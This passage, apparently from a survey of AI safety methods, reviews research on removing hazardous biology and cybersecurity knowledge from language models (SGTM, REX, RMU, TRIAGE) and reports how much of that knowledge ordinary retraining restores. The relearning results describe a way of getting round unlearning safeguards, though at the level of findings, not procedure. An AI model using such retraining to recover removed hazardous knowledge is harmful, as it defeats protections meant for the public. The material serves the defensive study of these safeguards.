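In one test, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two token counts, called leakage, was about 0.007. Ordinary filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

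Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. If the same rates applied to a single fact, 50 missed documents would teach a model no more than one document normally would. That is a big extrapolation from a whole language to one fact. Hazardous biology is also harder to separate from ordinary biology than Spanish is from English, because the two kinds of biology overlap.

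A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At the same level of general performance, SGTM left the model with less biology knowledge than either of two filters did, but training took about 5% more computing power. Restoring the lost biology performance took 92 million biology tokens after SGTM, 85 million and 92 million after the two filters, and only 13 million after RMU.

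Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than current systems and that biology, at nearly 4% of the text, is probably more common than real hazardous material. Absorption depends on labelled examples, so if a subject is very rare, the model may never learn to use the reserved part for it.

SGTM requires training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

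REX copies the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does, and adds the copies to the model as new experts. It then trains the model so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the original ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge. The developer can also keep a full version, with the new experts, for approved users.

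Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. After another 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, biology accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. When the model was treated only with RMU, the strongest of nine competing methods, the same fine-tuning raised biology accuracy from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%.

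The comparison favours REX in one respect, because Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the model for fine-tuning, then deleted them again before testing the public version. The experts could therefore absorb some of the hazardous knowledge that returned, and deleting them would remove it. This is a fair test of a developer's own further training, but someone who downloads the public model would fine-tune it without those experts.

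### How much returns after unlearning

Hazardous knowledge often returns quickly after ordinary unlearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split deduplicated WMDP material into two parts with as little overlap in content as possible. They made the model unlearn both parts, retrained it on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows their results for RMU alongside the result from Jin and colleagues.

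| Model and subject | Original | After RMU | After more training | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, biology | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |

The retraining in the Llama tests did not include the answers to the test questions, so most of the knowledge that returned must have remained in the weights. RMU had also damaged the model's general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity test.

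Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to the directions in which unlearning changes a model's activations. A few directions account for most of the variation between texts, and standard methods mainly change those. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction k is

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

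A method that concentrates unlearning in low-variance directions, combined with two other techniques, reduced accuracy on cybersecurity to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 64.7%. So the rapid return of hazardous knowledge after retraining is partly a weakness of particular unlearning methods rather than a fixed property of the knowledge.

A small recovery in accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that unlearning removed the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested 12 unlearning methods on WMDP. On Llama-3.1-8B, retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after its variant Adaptive-RMU. Retraining restored almost no accuracy after GA and GD, because they had severely damaged the model, or after three other methods, because they had barely changed it.

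TRIAGE also tests neighbouring subjects, such as virology, college biology and computer security, that the model is supposed to retain. RMU lowered accuracy by a relative 48% on hazardous questions and 28% on neighbouring ones. Adaptive-RMU lowered it by 54% and 49%.

Ataee and Triantafillou measured how sensitive a model's predictions on a text are to small changes in each weight, before and after unlearning. The unlearning method RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on neighbouring text and 0.2% on general text. This suggests that RMU does not cleanly separate hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the ordinary science around them. However, the pattern differed between models, and the researchers stress that such changes don't show whether knowledge has been removed.

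Hazardous knowledge survives unlearning and overlaps with widely published science, but this does not establish that models store it as they store common facts. Arbitrary facts can return in the same way, as the random strings in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* did.

Relearning tests also provide little evidence about the rarest hazardous facts. Models are less likely to have learned these facts, or to recall them when asked, so the original scores depend on few of them. The results in the table therefore mostly reflect more common hazardous knowledge and whatever the models could work out from general science.
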